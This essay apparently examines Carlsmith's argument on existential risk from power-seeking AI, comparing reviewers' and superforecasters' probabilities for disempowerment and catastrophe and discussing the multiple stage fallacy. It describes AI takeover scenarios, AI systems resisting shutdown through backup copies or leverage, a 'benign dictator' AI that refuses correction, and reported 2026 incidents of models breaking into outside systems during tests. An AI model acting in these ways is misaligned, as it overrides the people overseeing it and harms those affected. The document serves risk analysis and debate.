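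Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same pandemic. In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he argued that societies are far too afraid of new technology. Authorities halted use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a more contagious variant was spreading. No country deliberately infected volunteers in 2020 to test vaccines sooner, although he thought this could have brought vaccination forward by more than six months. Competitive pressure should have pushed some country to do it, because that country would have gained a huge advantage over its rivals. He expected people to take extraordinary steps to shut down AI systems that started to go wrong.

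Both men may be right about Covid. Most of Aschenbrenner's examples are of authorities refusing to allow something new, which regulators are often good at. Soares's example is of stopping something that people already do and want to continue. That is closer to the problem after an AI disaster, when hospitals and banks may depend on the systems that must be removed. But nuclear power was also an established industry with wealthy owners, and accidents still turned many people against it. Carlsmith gave Soares the examples of Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, both much smaller disasters than Covid.

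Carlsmith also described a failure that he thought would change minds. A rogue AI system crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people, and the survivors stop it by turning off the entire internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. Carlsmith could easily imagine research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb each other's largest computing centres. Soares agreed that this might be enough to disrupt business as usual, but he didn't expect it to happen, because the system would have to be strong enough to kill 50 million people but too weak to kill everyone.

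Carlsmith himself used the same reasoning against Aschenbrenner, who had imagined a frightening failure leading to a moratorium, during which people would use narrower AI systems to solve alignment. Carlsmith thought that a worldwide halt to a profitable industry would be hard to achieve, and that few systems would be frightening enough to cause one but still fail to take over.

Aschenbrenner also pointed out that countries mobilized when the Nazis threatened to take over the world. But Carlsmith expected that in most futures where humans lose power, they would want very badly to stop it and be unable to. A strong political reaction helps only if people can still find the systems, switch them off and manage without them.

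### The evidence from 2026

AI developers had failures to correct in 2026, when models from several companies broke into outsiders' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) judged that its own models had behaved in a misaligned way because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it assessed.

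Unauthorised access is one of Carlsmith's examples of a warning shot, but these models were trying to complete an assigned task, not gather power for later use. The incidents are better evidence that developers can lose control of what a model does than that models will try to keep control.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Carlsmith had worried that competition would push companies to release systems they knew were unsafe, but OpenAI held this model back despite intense competition. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Outsiders can't tell from a release whether a company has fixed the cause of a problem or only the behaviour that its tests can detect.

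Governments also responded, though less firmly. On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of them have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Members of Congress have made three major proposals, each of which would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the AI policy publication Transformer (2026).

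Under one of these proposals, most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If the time horizons that METR measures kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period. Models would then be handling tasks 32 times as long, so a law might first apply to AI very different from the systems that prompted it.

This is mildly good news about the early stages of correction. People noticed failures, at least one company gave up a planned release, and politicians drafted rules before damage came anywhere near a trillion dollars. Aschenbrenner would have predicted much of this, and Soares might reply that voluntary promises and unpassed bills are signs of a wasted warning.

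But the evidence is more relevant to whether a trillion-dollar failure will happen than to whether people could recover from one. Switching off a model during a test delays and embarrasses its developer, while switching off systems that run payments, hospitals and power grids could kill people, especially if the systems resist. The public record also leaves out any failures that nobody detected, so we can't infer from a run of successful corrections how many systems are behaving well only until they would gain by misbehaving.

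### Whether the loss would be permanent

Humans could lose nearly all their power to AI systems and later win it back. That would be a terrible period of history, but it wouldn't satisfy the Disempowerment premise, which requires the loss to be permanent. The premise therefore combines two probabilities:

P(permanent loss) = P(loss) × P(no recovery, given loss)

Carlsmith's 40% estimate for permanent human disempowerment doesn't separate the chance that humans lose power from the chance that they never regain it. It could mean a 50% chance of losing power and, if that happens, an 80% chance of never regaining it, or it could mean 80% and 50%. He argues that humans could lose power in much more detail than he argues that the loss would be permanent.

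In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales draws a related distinction between the empowerment of AI and the disempowerment of humans, and asks what has to be true of the world for the first to lead to the second. AI systems could become very powerful while humans kept a good deal of power, much as a country can stay independent beside a much stronger neighbour.

Carlsmith's most direct support for the claim that disempowerment would be permanent is a short passage about sharing power. He considers cases in which people can't get rid of a misaligned system, or aren't willing to accept the harm of doing so. The system might have so many backup copies that people would have to shut down the internet or destroy every existing computer, or it might control weapons so powerful that fighting on would be ruinous. People might then compromise with the system, or confine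 it to a limited area of activity. Carlsmith finds these cases strange to imagine and doesn't analyse them in depth, but he doubts that such an arrangement would last. A system with long-term goals would still seek more power, and it would keep getting chances to take it for as long as it existed.

This is a good reason to think that a truce would be unstable, but an unstable truce can collapse in either direction. Suppose that in each decade the AI systems have a chance a of taking the rest of the power, and humans have a chance h of removing the systems. If only one of these can happen in a decade and the chances stay the same, the AI systems eventually win with probability:

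a / (a + h)

If a is 10% and h is 20%, humans win two times out of three. For a superintelligence, a would presumably be far larger than h, and Carlsmith's conclusion would follow. For limited systems, h could easily be larger than a, particularly if the systems still relied on people to mine metals, repair power lines and build chips.

Permanence is also a very demanding condition. Suppose humans have lost power and have only a 5% chance in each decade of regaining it. The chance that they are still without it after n decades is:

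0.95^n

If AI control had a 60% chance of surviving each century, it would have only a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years. The loss would be permanent only if the chance of recovery fell almost to zero and stayed there. Human extinction would make recovery impossible. AI systems might also prevent it by improving themselves or building better successors until no human rebellion could succeed. They could stay in power longer than any dictator because they don't age and can keep spare copies of themselves.

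Limited systems could therefore begin a permanent disempowerment, but unless they caused extinction, they would probably need help from stronger systems to complete it. This weakens the claim that Carlsmith's argument works without superintelligence. The stronger systems would have to be good enough at nearly everything that people couldn't use their remaining advantages to take power back. They still wouldn't have to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and the argument doesn't need a superintelligent system at the start. Carlsmith's deadline adds another difficulty, because the loss has to be beyond recovery by 2070.

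Thorstad was sceptical about permanent disempowerment when he reviewed Carlsmith's draft. In his 2026 paper, he mentions that one could distinguish several notions of disempowerment and doubt that the worst will happen, but he leaves that argument to others and asks why AI systems would seek so much power in the first place. Their motive also affects whether disempowerment would be permanent. A system that seizes a data centre to finish a ten-year project has little reason to keep it after the project ends, so permanent disempowerment requires systems that seek to keep their power or have goals that are never completed.

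## The probabilities reviewers and superforecasters gave

People who read Carlsmith's draft and answered the same questions he did gave probabilities of Disempowerment from well below 1% to 95%. Twelve of Open Philanthropy's reviewers let Carlsmith publish their answers, but a thirteenth, an academic economist who works on AI, did not.

Each reviewer filled in a questionnaire that went through the report part by part and asked for objections and a rough probability for each premise. It suggested treating these probabilities as bets. For example, someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die lands on 1 than if the event happens.

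### The twelve reviews

In this table, "both together" is the product of the High-impact failures and Disempowerment figures. It is the chance, given the first three premises, that AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage and then permanently disempower humanity.

| Reviewer | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Both together | Overall estimate, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |
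| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 1% | Below 0.001% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 40% | 26% | 5% |
| Ben Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| David Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
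| Eli Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure | Over 77% |

The median of the reviewers' eleven Disempowerment answers was 50%, higher than Carlsmith's 40%, but their median overall estimate was just under 3%, lower than his 5%.

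The two medians diverge because every Disempowerment figure is conditional on that reviewer's earlier premises. Anonymous 1 gave Disempowerment 90% but High-impact failures only 10%, expecting warning shots to lead people to fix problems before they caused a trillion dollars of damage. If that much damage happens anyway, people have already failed to fix the problems, so it makes sense to be pessimistic about what comes next. Wallace, a philosopher, gave Disempowerment 75% but thought there was only a 10% chance that APS systems would become feasible by 2070, and neither reviewer expected humans to be disempowered.

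Multiplying the probabilities of the two premises removes part of this problem. The reviewers' median is then 20%, a little below Carlsmith's 26%. Garfinkel would have preferred to combine the premises from the start. In his answers to the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he wrote that he didn't know what to picture when he imagined an AI system doing a trillion dollars of damage. It might be a financial crash, a virus that leaks from a laboratory, a policy that slows economic growth or the collapse of a very valuable company. Some of these would require much more frightening misalignment than others, so they would have very different implications for what happens next.

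Carlsmith agreed that the High-impact failures premise was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might outgrow human institutions without damaging anything. For example, they might build a thriving economy of their own and go to space much faster than humans. Humans could then lose nearly all their influence over the future even though the premise was false.

Soares combined even more of the argument. He gave 85% to Timelines, 95% to a premise similar to Alignment difficulty, and 95% to an existential catastrophe if both hold. His probability for Disempowerment, given a trillion-dollar failure, would therefore have to be at least about 95%.

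#### Why the reviewers disagreed

Several reviewers who gave low total probabilities expected safety to improve along with capability. Wallace suspected that people won't work out how to build APS systems without also coming to understand the systems' goals. Anonymous 1 thought that making an AI system more capable might require better control over its decisions. Aschenbrenner expected developers to solve the more basic alignment problems because a system that doesn't do roughly what people want is useless to them. These are mainly reasons to doubt that misaligned systems will do great damage, and they have less bearing on what happens if they do.

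The reviewers who gave high total probabilities had less faith in the people making the decisions. Nanda thought Carlsmith treated the decision to deploy a system too much like a rational weighing of pros and cons and neglected human biases. Lifland thought Carlsmith underrated the problems that arise when many actors can build dangerous systems. Reviewers' disagreement about disempowerment itself was mostly over how well rivals would keep AI systems in check and how well people would respond to warnings.

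Thorstad's total probability is about one in five million. A commenter under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* laughed at it and told the reviewers to practise their calibration. Another commenter replied that extremely low probabilities are not wrong in principle, since anyone who divides their belief among millions of possibilities has to give most of them very little.

The second commenter is right, but Thorstad's 0.5% for Disempowerment is hard to defend with his best-known objection. He doubts that AI systems would seek much power, and in 2026 he still argued that nobody has established a version of instrumental convergence strong enough for the argument. That doubt fits his 0.1% for Alignment difficulty, which is the main reason his total is so low. With Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment, his total would still have been only about 0.002%. But the Disempowerment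 estimate assumes that AI systems have already sought enough power to do a trillion dollars of damage, so most of his doubt about their motives should no longer apply. His scepticism that disempowerment would be permanent is a better reason for a low figure.

### The Good Judgment study

Superforecasters are people selected because their short-term forecasts have been unusually accurate. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have a group of superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions.

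Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, read the report and answered the questions alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where these superforecasters, and others who joined them, could challenge each other's views and change their forecasts. It reopened the questions for a last round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's most recent forecasts.

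| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | 21 superforecasters alone, September 2022 | Larger group, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, because they thought people would be more likely to build APS systems and would find it harder to make them safe. But they were far more optimistic about what would follow. In May 2023 they gave High-impact failures 25% and Disempowerment 5%. Multiplied together, these give about 1.3%, compared with Carlsmith's 26%.

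Carlsmith got 5% by multiplying the probabilities he gave his six premises, but each of the superforecasters' overall estimates is the median answer to a separate question. Multiplying their six medians for May 2023 would give only about 0.2%. Their estimate for Disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5%, but we can't attribute the fall to the discussion, because the second group included people who hadn't been in the first.

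Working alone, the superforecasters disagreed almost as much as the reviewers had. Their answers for Disempowerment ranged from 0% to 70%. The median was 13.5%, excluding one person who answered "less than 0.5%". Including that answer lowers it to 12%.

Expertise in AI made little difference to this premise but a large difference to the ones on either side of it:

| Median answer, working alone | Superforecasters with AI expertise | Superforecasters without it |
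|---|---|---|
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% |

The superforecasters who knew more about AI were, if anything, less worried, which is evidence against the explanation that superforecasters gave low numbers because they knew too little about it. But the two groups had only ten and eleven people, so these medians could easily have come out differently.

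#### The threshold the superforecasters had in mind

In May 2023 the superforecasters thought there was an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by then. The questions differ slightly, because a system can be feasible without anyone having built it. But the gap suggests the forecasters took Carlsmith's low threshold seriously and considered many futures in which there are APS systems but no AGI.

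Their 5% for Disempowerment is therefore an average that may cover systems of very different strength. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that AGI exists in half of the futures they were judging, and that weaker systems never disempower anyone. Their probability for the futures with AGI would then be 10%, because:

(50% × 10%) + (50% × 0%) = 5%

They also answered a question that didn't use Carlsmith's premises. If AGI exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it had lost control of AGI. This is much higher than their 1%, but it leaves out futures without AGI and allows another 130 years for the catastrophe to happen.

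#### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith wrote in October 2023 that he had moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. The arguments he had read hadn't changed his mind much, and he wasn't sure how far to defer to the estimates without arguments he found persuasive, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters' record is less proven. He also said he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

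Carlsmith is right that superforecasters can be excellent at predicting elections and wars a few months ahead without being any good at predicting whether humans will permanently lose power by 2070. But nobody, including Carlsmith, has a good record on questions like that, so this gives him as much reason to distrust his own probability as to discount theirs. His last reason justifies leaving his estimate unchanged only if the superforecasters were about as sceptical as he had expected.

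How far he should have moved also depends on how one combines the estimates. By then his own was more than 10%, and theirs was 1%. The ordinary average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, close to his 2021 estimate. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold increase and a tenfold decrease as equally large, is about 3%.

### How much this one premise can change

If all of Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, the overall probability is:

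65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × D × 95% ≈ 12.8% × D

Here D is the probability of Disempowerment. Putting the other answers into the formula gives:

| D | Who gave it | Total with Carlsmith's other figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Thorstad | 0.06% |
| 5% | Superforecasters, May 2023 | 0.6% |
| 13.5% | Superforecasters working alone | 1.7% |
| 40% | Carlsmith | 5.1% |
| 50% | Median reviewer | 6.4% |
| 95% | Kokotajlo | 12% |

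Someone who disagrees with Carlsmith only about this premise can put the total risk anywhere from 0 to 12.8%. Substituting Kokotajlo's 95% for Carlsmith's figure gives a total of 12%, far below Kokotajlo's own estimate of 65%. Most of his disagreement with Carlsmith is about whether people will build misaligned systems and let them do great damage.

Of all the premises, Disempowerment lowers the superforecasters' overall probability the most relative to Carlsmith's. Their final answer for that premise is one-eighth of his. Their lower answers for High-impact failures and Catastrophe each reduce the overall probability by a factor of about two and a half, while their higher answers for the first three premises together double it.

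### Would losing power be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith gave the Catastrophe premise 95%, and most of the reviewers who estimated it gave at least 75%. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, and the superforecasters' final figure was 40%. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, his total would fall from 5.1% to 2.7% using Aschenbrenner's figure and to 2.2% using the superforecasters'. The disagreement is about what the AI systems would do with the future once they controlled it.

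#### Would people give way only to tolerable systems?

In the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner argued that AI systems that manage to take over probably won't be very bad. People would fight hard against a system with terrible goals and would probably win, so most systems that stayed in power would be ones people didn't mind very much.

Aschenbrenner imagined an AI system that maximises GDP. It understands what GDP is, so it doesn't just falsify the statistics, and since GDP is a fairly good guide to human welfare, the results are fairly good. It might neglect opera because it doesn't see the intrinsic value of culture. He thought society already does something like maximise GDP, and that an AI system might do it better, for instance by settling space. He compared the typical AI takeover to an election won by a party one doesn't support.

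Carlsmith thought this argument made resistance look too easy. He also doubted that a world run to maximise GDP would be pleasant. GDP and welfare rise together in today's economy, but a system that pushed GDP as high as it could go might find ways to raise it that helped no one. Carlsmith worried that AI systems' goals would have nothing to do with what people care about, not that the systems would be evil. He thought very few goals would lead to a good future if a powerful system pursued them to the limit.

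People can drive out a weak system if they hate what it is doing, so the weak systems that remain should be fairly tolerable. This doesn't hold for systems too strong to remove. If making the loss permanent takes much stronger systems, as seems likely, Aschenbrenner's filter would fail when it matters most.

His 50% for Catastrophe may also count some of his optimism twice. He had already tried to exclude harmless takeovers from his 20% for Disempowerment, so he shouldn't lower his figure for Catastrophe again to account for them. He acknowledged that his views didn't fit well into Carlsmith's premises, and said he would have given Catastrophe an even lower figure if he had counted the milder cases under Disempowerment.

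#### Could AI systems have better values than people?

Aschenbrenner's separate reason for his 50% was that AI systems might have better values than humans. Evolution crudely selected for survival and reproduction, yet it produced creatures with a sophisticated morality. He saw no reason why training couldn't do the same for AI, and thought a more intelligent system would be more likely to know what is right. Since he couldn't tell whether AI systems would have better values than humans, he halved the probability.

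Carlsmith thought that training a system to maximise clicks on a website would not give it something like human morality. In his view, what is right for us to pursue depends closely on what we happen to care about, and a misaligned system would probably not care about the same things. He accepted that intelligent agents might all learn some forms of cooperation because cooperation is useful, but he didn't expect this to protect the weak as much as the weak would like.

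Part of this dispute is about the nature of morality, and forecasting can't settle that part. Someone has a reason to give Catastrophe a lower probability than Carlsmith did if they think that moral truths exist independently of what anyone wants, that intelligence helps to discover them, and that a system that discovers them will act on them.

#### Garfinkel's milder cases

Garfinkel gave Catastrophe 75%. He imagined an AI system that behaves like a benign dictator. It cares about human welfare and inequality, and its only serious fault is that it won't let anyone switch it off or change it. If human values are likely to get worse over time, the present generation might even be better off with such a dictator. Carlsmith was inclined to say that this isn't the disempowerment he had in mind, as long as people can still direct large amounts of resources as they wish.

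Competition might also shape AI systems similarly whether or not people solve alignment. If only certain kinds of digital mind can survive against their rivals, those kinds may dominate the distant future either way. Losing human power by accident would then change less than Carlsmith supposed, a point he found helpful.

Garfinkel's last case concerned the interests of AI systems. Humans who stayed in control might enslave AI systems, create ones that suffer, or allow far fewer to exist than would be morally best. Humans might also be very unwilling to give up power, in which case AI systems could gain it only by accident. Tarsney, a philosopher who gave Catastrophe a probability of 80%, likewise thought it plausible that in some of these futures humans should have given the systems power but didn't.

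These cases are good reasons to go below 95%, but not strong reasons to go below 50%. Each describes a way the loss could turn out well, but none shows that this is likely when a system has badly chosen goals.

The disagreement may also be partly about what the question means. Garfinkel found "disempowerment" hard to define. He asked whether it would cover the world of Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which computer copies of human minds run the economy. Carlsmith was inclined to count such copies as human, but said that if they weren't, the answer would depend on how far people had intended the change. He described as an edge case a future in which humans willingly trade away their power but wouldn't have wanted the result if they had thought it through.

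Some people also seem to have misread the Catastrophe premise. One superforecaster gave it 10% but gave an overall estimate of 15%. If the overall estimate is the probability that all six premises are true, it can't be higher than the probability of Catastrophe, the last premise, given the other five. Anonymous 2 gave Catastrophe far less than 0.1%, which the published summary of the reviews marks as a possible misreading. The superforecasters' 40% is therefore weak evidence that they expected AI systems to rule well.

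### Sceptics and worried experts after eight weeks together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about AI risk would converge if they had enough time to talk. It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven AI experts who were concerned about the risk. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

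| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

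The groups hardly converged, and many of those who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for their continued disagreement.

Both groups expected AI to become extremely capable this century. They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, as did the Good Judgment forecasters and Carlsmith. The sceptics expected about four centuries to pass before AI displaced humans as the main influence on the world. Some thought that AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people after AI could do most intellectual work. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every human would remain hard for an advanced AI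 system, and how well society would respond to danger.

These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. This comparison, like Carlsmith's with chimpanzees, best fits AI that is broadly superior to humans.

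The Forecasting Research Institute also asked both groups to look for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can, for example, copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The sceptics mostly wanted to see real demonstrations of harmful power-seeking or new lethal technologies, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 might shift a sceptic's view only a little, because those models were pursuing assigned tasks.

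The 0.12% came from participants the institute chose for being sceptical, just as it chose the others for being worried, so it should not be treated as the view of superforecasters in general. In the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger group of superforecasters put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and experts put it at 3%. None of these figures can replace a probability for Disempowerment. The tournament's definition of extinction required that fewer than 5,000 people survive, which excluded a future in which eight billion people lived comfortably under permanent AI rule.

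### Forecasts of AI progress in 2026

Forecasters have since come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

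The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Multiplying the superforecasters' figures gives a rough chance of AGI by 2047:

80% × 50% = 40%

In the Good Judgment study, superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. The people and definitions differ, so the comparison only roughly measures the change in opinion, but a shift of more than twenty years is hard to explain by wording alone. Among people who answered the institute's question about AI's importance in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters also raised their expectations about twice as much as experts did.

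Even these forecasts may be too cautious. The panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median superforecaster said 3.5 hours and the median expert said 3.4. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters expected AI to reach eight hours in 2028, and experts expected 2030. But AI would reach eight hours in about October 2026 if this measure doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR found for tasks that models complete half the time.

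Errors like this don't justify ignoring superforecasters' views on AI risk altogether, though some AI researchers and professional forecasters cite them as a reason to do so. If the Good Judgment forecasters were wrong only about Timelines, and the probability should have been 100% instead of 80%, their overall estimate would rise from 1% to 1.25%. For their estimate to come close to Carlsmith's, they would also have to be wrong about what happens after people build APS systems, and the 2026 survey didn't ask about disempowerment.

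But faster progress could affect that too. If capable systems arrive in 2030 instead of 2060, they have forty years to gain power before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline instead of ten, and people have less time to prepare for them. A superforecaster who gave 5% because they assumed the world changes slowly now has a reason to raise that estimate.

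## Whether multiplying many stages distorts the total

If six premises each have a 60% chance of being true, multiplying those chances gives a total of less than 5%. Someone who expects a catastrophe could therefore end up with a low probability just by splitting the argument into enough premises.

Carlsmith listed three ways that multiplying the probabilities of many stages could mislead people. They may fail to imagine how their beliefs would change if the earlier premises came true. They may avoid assigning very high probabilities, so every extra premise lowers the total. And the conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false.

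### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already named this problem the "multiple stage fallacy" in a Facebook post. Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance:

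0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%

When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages based on his original view of Trump. Having survived four stages, Trump was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had believed.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages going well. He conceded that it is very hard to imagine having really seen several surprising things happen, and that the first version of his estimate had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure.

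But Kaufman still thought the method was good. Businesses use it to predict how many people will become customers, by estimating how many get through each step, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the final figure. He added that two examples weren't enough to show whether the method usually helps or hurts. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

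The multiplication itself is sound. If the total is wrong, either the probabilities are wrong or the premises leave out some routes to the conclusion.

### Updating on the earlier premises

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that society is either competent or incompetent at handling dangerous AI, with an equal chance of each.

| | Competent society | Incompetent society | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
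| High-impact failures | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Disempowerment, given such failures | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Both | 3% | 72% | 37.5% |

The chance that both premises are true is 37.5%, but multiplying the first two averages gives only 27%. The mistake is in the 45%, which treats the two kinds of society as equally likely even after a trillion-dollar failure. Incompetent societies have most of those failures, so by then there is a 75% chance that society is incompetent. The right figure for Disempowerment is:

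(25% × 10%) + (75% × 80%) = 62.5%

Multiplying 60% by 62.5% gives 37.5%, as it should.

If Carlsmith had made an error of this size, correcting it would raise his total from 5.1% to about 7.1%. That is a large change, but the total would still be far below Soares's 77%. Carlsmith's 40% for Disempowerment also reflects at least some of this updating. Simple averages can also make disempowerment look too likely, as they would if most trillion-dollar failures came from clumsy systems that were easy to catch.

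In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that the premises probably share a common cause. If the first one or two stages that someone named in advance occur, that person was probably right about something deeper, and the later stages should become very likely.

Carlsmith agreed with the principle and suggested possible common causes, such as a fast take-off, general incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he thought that how hard alignment is has little to do with when AI arrives or how well people respond. He also thought a good argument should make any common cause a premise. In Silver's case, that would mean asking directly whether Trump was a very effective campaigner.

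### Would a shorter argument give a higher total?

Soares's second complaint was that people who try to sound reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability of about 50%. With n premises, the total then tends towards 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between these two figures, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected this habit.

Soares also tried both lengths himself. His three premises gave 77%, while a quick attempt at all six gave:

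85% × 100% × 90% × 95% × 95% × 100% ≈ 69%

His beliefs hadn't changed, but three more premises had cost him eight percentage points.

Carlsmith's appendix has a three-premise version too. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder than building misaligned systems that look attractive, and 20% to the resulting systems disempowering humans on a catastrophic scale. The 35% is a little lower than the 40% in the longer argument because it no longer assumes strong incentives, without which risky systems would look less attractive. The total is:

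65% × 35% × 20% ≈ 4.6%

The shorter version in Carlsmith's appendix gives a slightly lower estimate than his six-premise argument. It should give one at least as high, because it also covers futures without strong incentives. If the extra premises had lowered his estimate, we might expect the shorter version to give a much higher number. But Carlsmith had rounded his figures, tried to keep the versions consistent, and got used to thinking in terms of six premises, so the appendix is only weak evidence that the argument's length did not distort his estimate.

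Carlsmith also pointed out that it can be hard to see how much a short argument requires. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Stating this as one claim doesn't make it more likely, and we should judge its parts separately. He thought the AI argument had at least two parts, since AI has to arrive and people then have to lose to it. He considered three premises close to the minimum. He made the same point about undivided claims in the comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*.

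Moderate changes to the probability of every premise affect the total more than the choice between three premises and six. If all six probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 61% to give Carlsmith's 5%, and about 86% to give 40%, the top of his range. Someone moderately more pessimistic about each step can therefore arrive at a risk estimate eight times as high.

### Routes that the premises leave out

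To correct for the third worry, we need to know what share of catastrophes would happen with at least one premise false. If that share is L, then:

total risk = product of the premises / (1 − L)

Carlsmith's suggestion of adding a percentage point or two to his total implies that L, the share of such catastrophes that happen outside his premises, is between about 16% and 28%. If L were 50%, his total would double to about 10%.

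He told Soares that he didn't think the share was close to half. Almost any story in which AI systems take over includes enormous damage and human disempowerment, so those premises exclude very little. He thought the most likely exceptions were futures where incentives are weaker, or where alignment is easy but people get it wrong anyway. Soares had in mind a larger and vaguer category of futures that violate some part of the premises in a way nobody predicted.

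### Whether survival needs many things to go right

The appendix also turns the argument around and asks for the chance that things go well. Some people think it prudent to give any claim a low probability, and Carlsmith wanted to see whether the wording affected his answers. In the short version, people are safe if APS systems aren't feasible (35%), if alignment isn't much harder (65%), or if the systems don't disempower humans (80%). Each probability supposes that the earlier ways of being safe have failed:

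35% + (65% × 65%) + (65% × 35% × 80%) ≈ 95%

Soares replied that this doesn't address his complaint, because people now need only one of the three things to go right, so middling probabilities make survival look likely. At 50% each, people survive seven times out of eight, and with six such chances they survive 63 times out of 64.

He offered an argument in which survival needs several things at once: at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might say:

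50% × 75% × 60% = 22.5%

Soares used these figures as an illustration, not as his own estimates. He wanted to show that a forecaster who seems cautious can get a high or a low risk, depending on whether they multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for catastrophe or those of the steps needed to avoid it.

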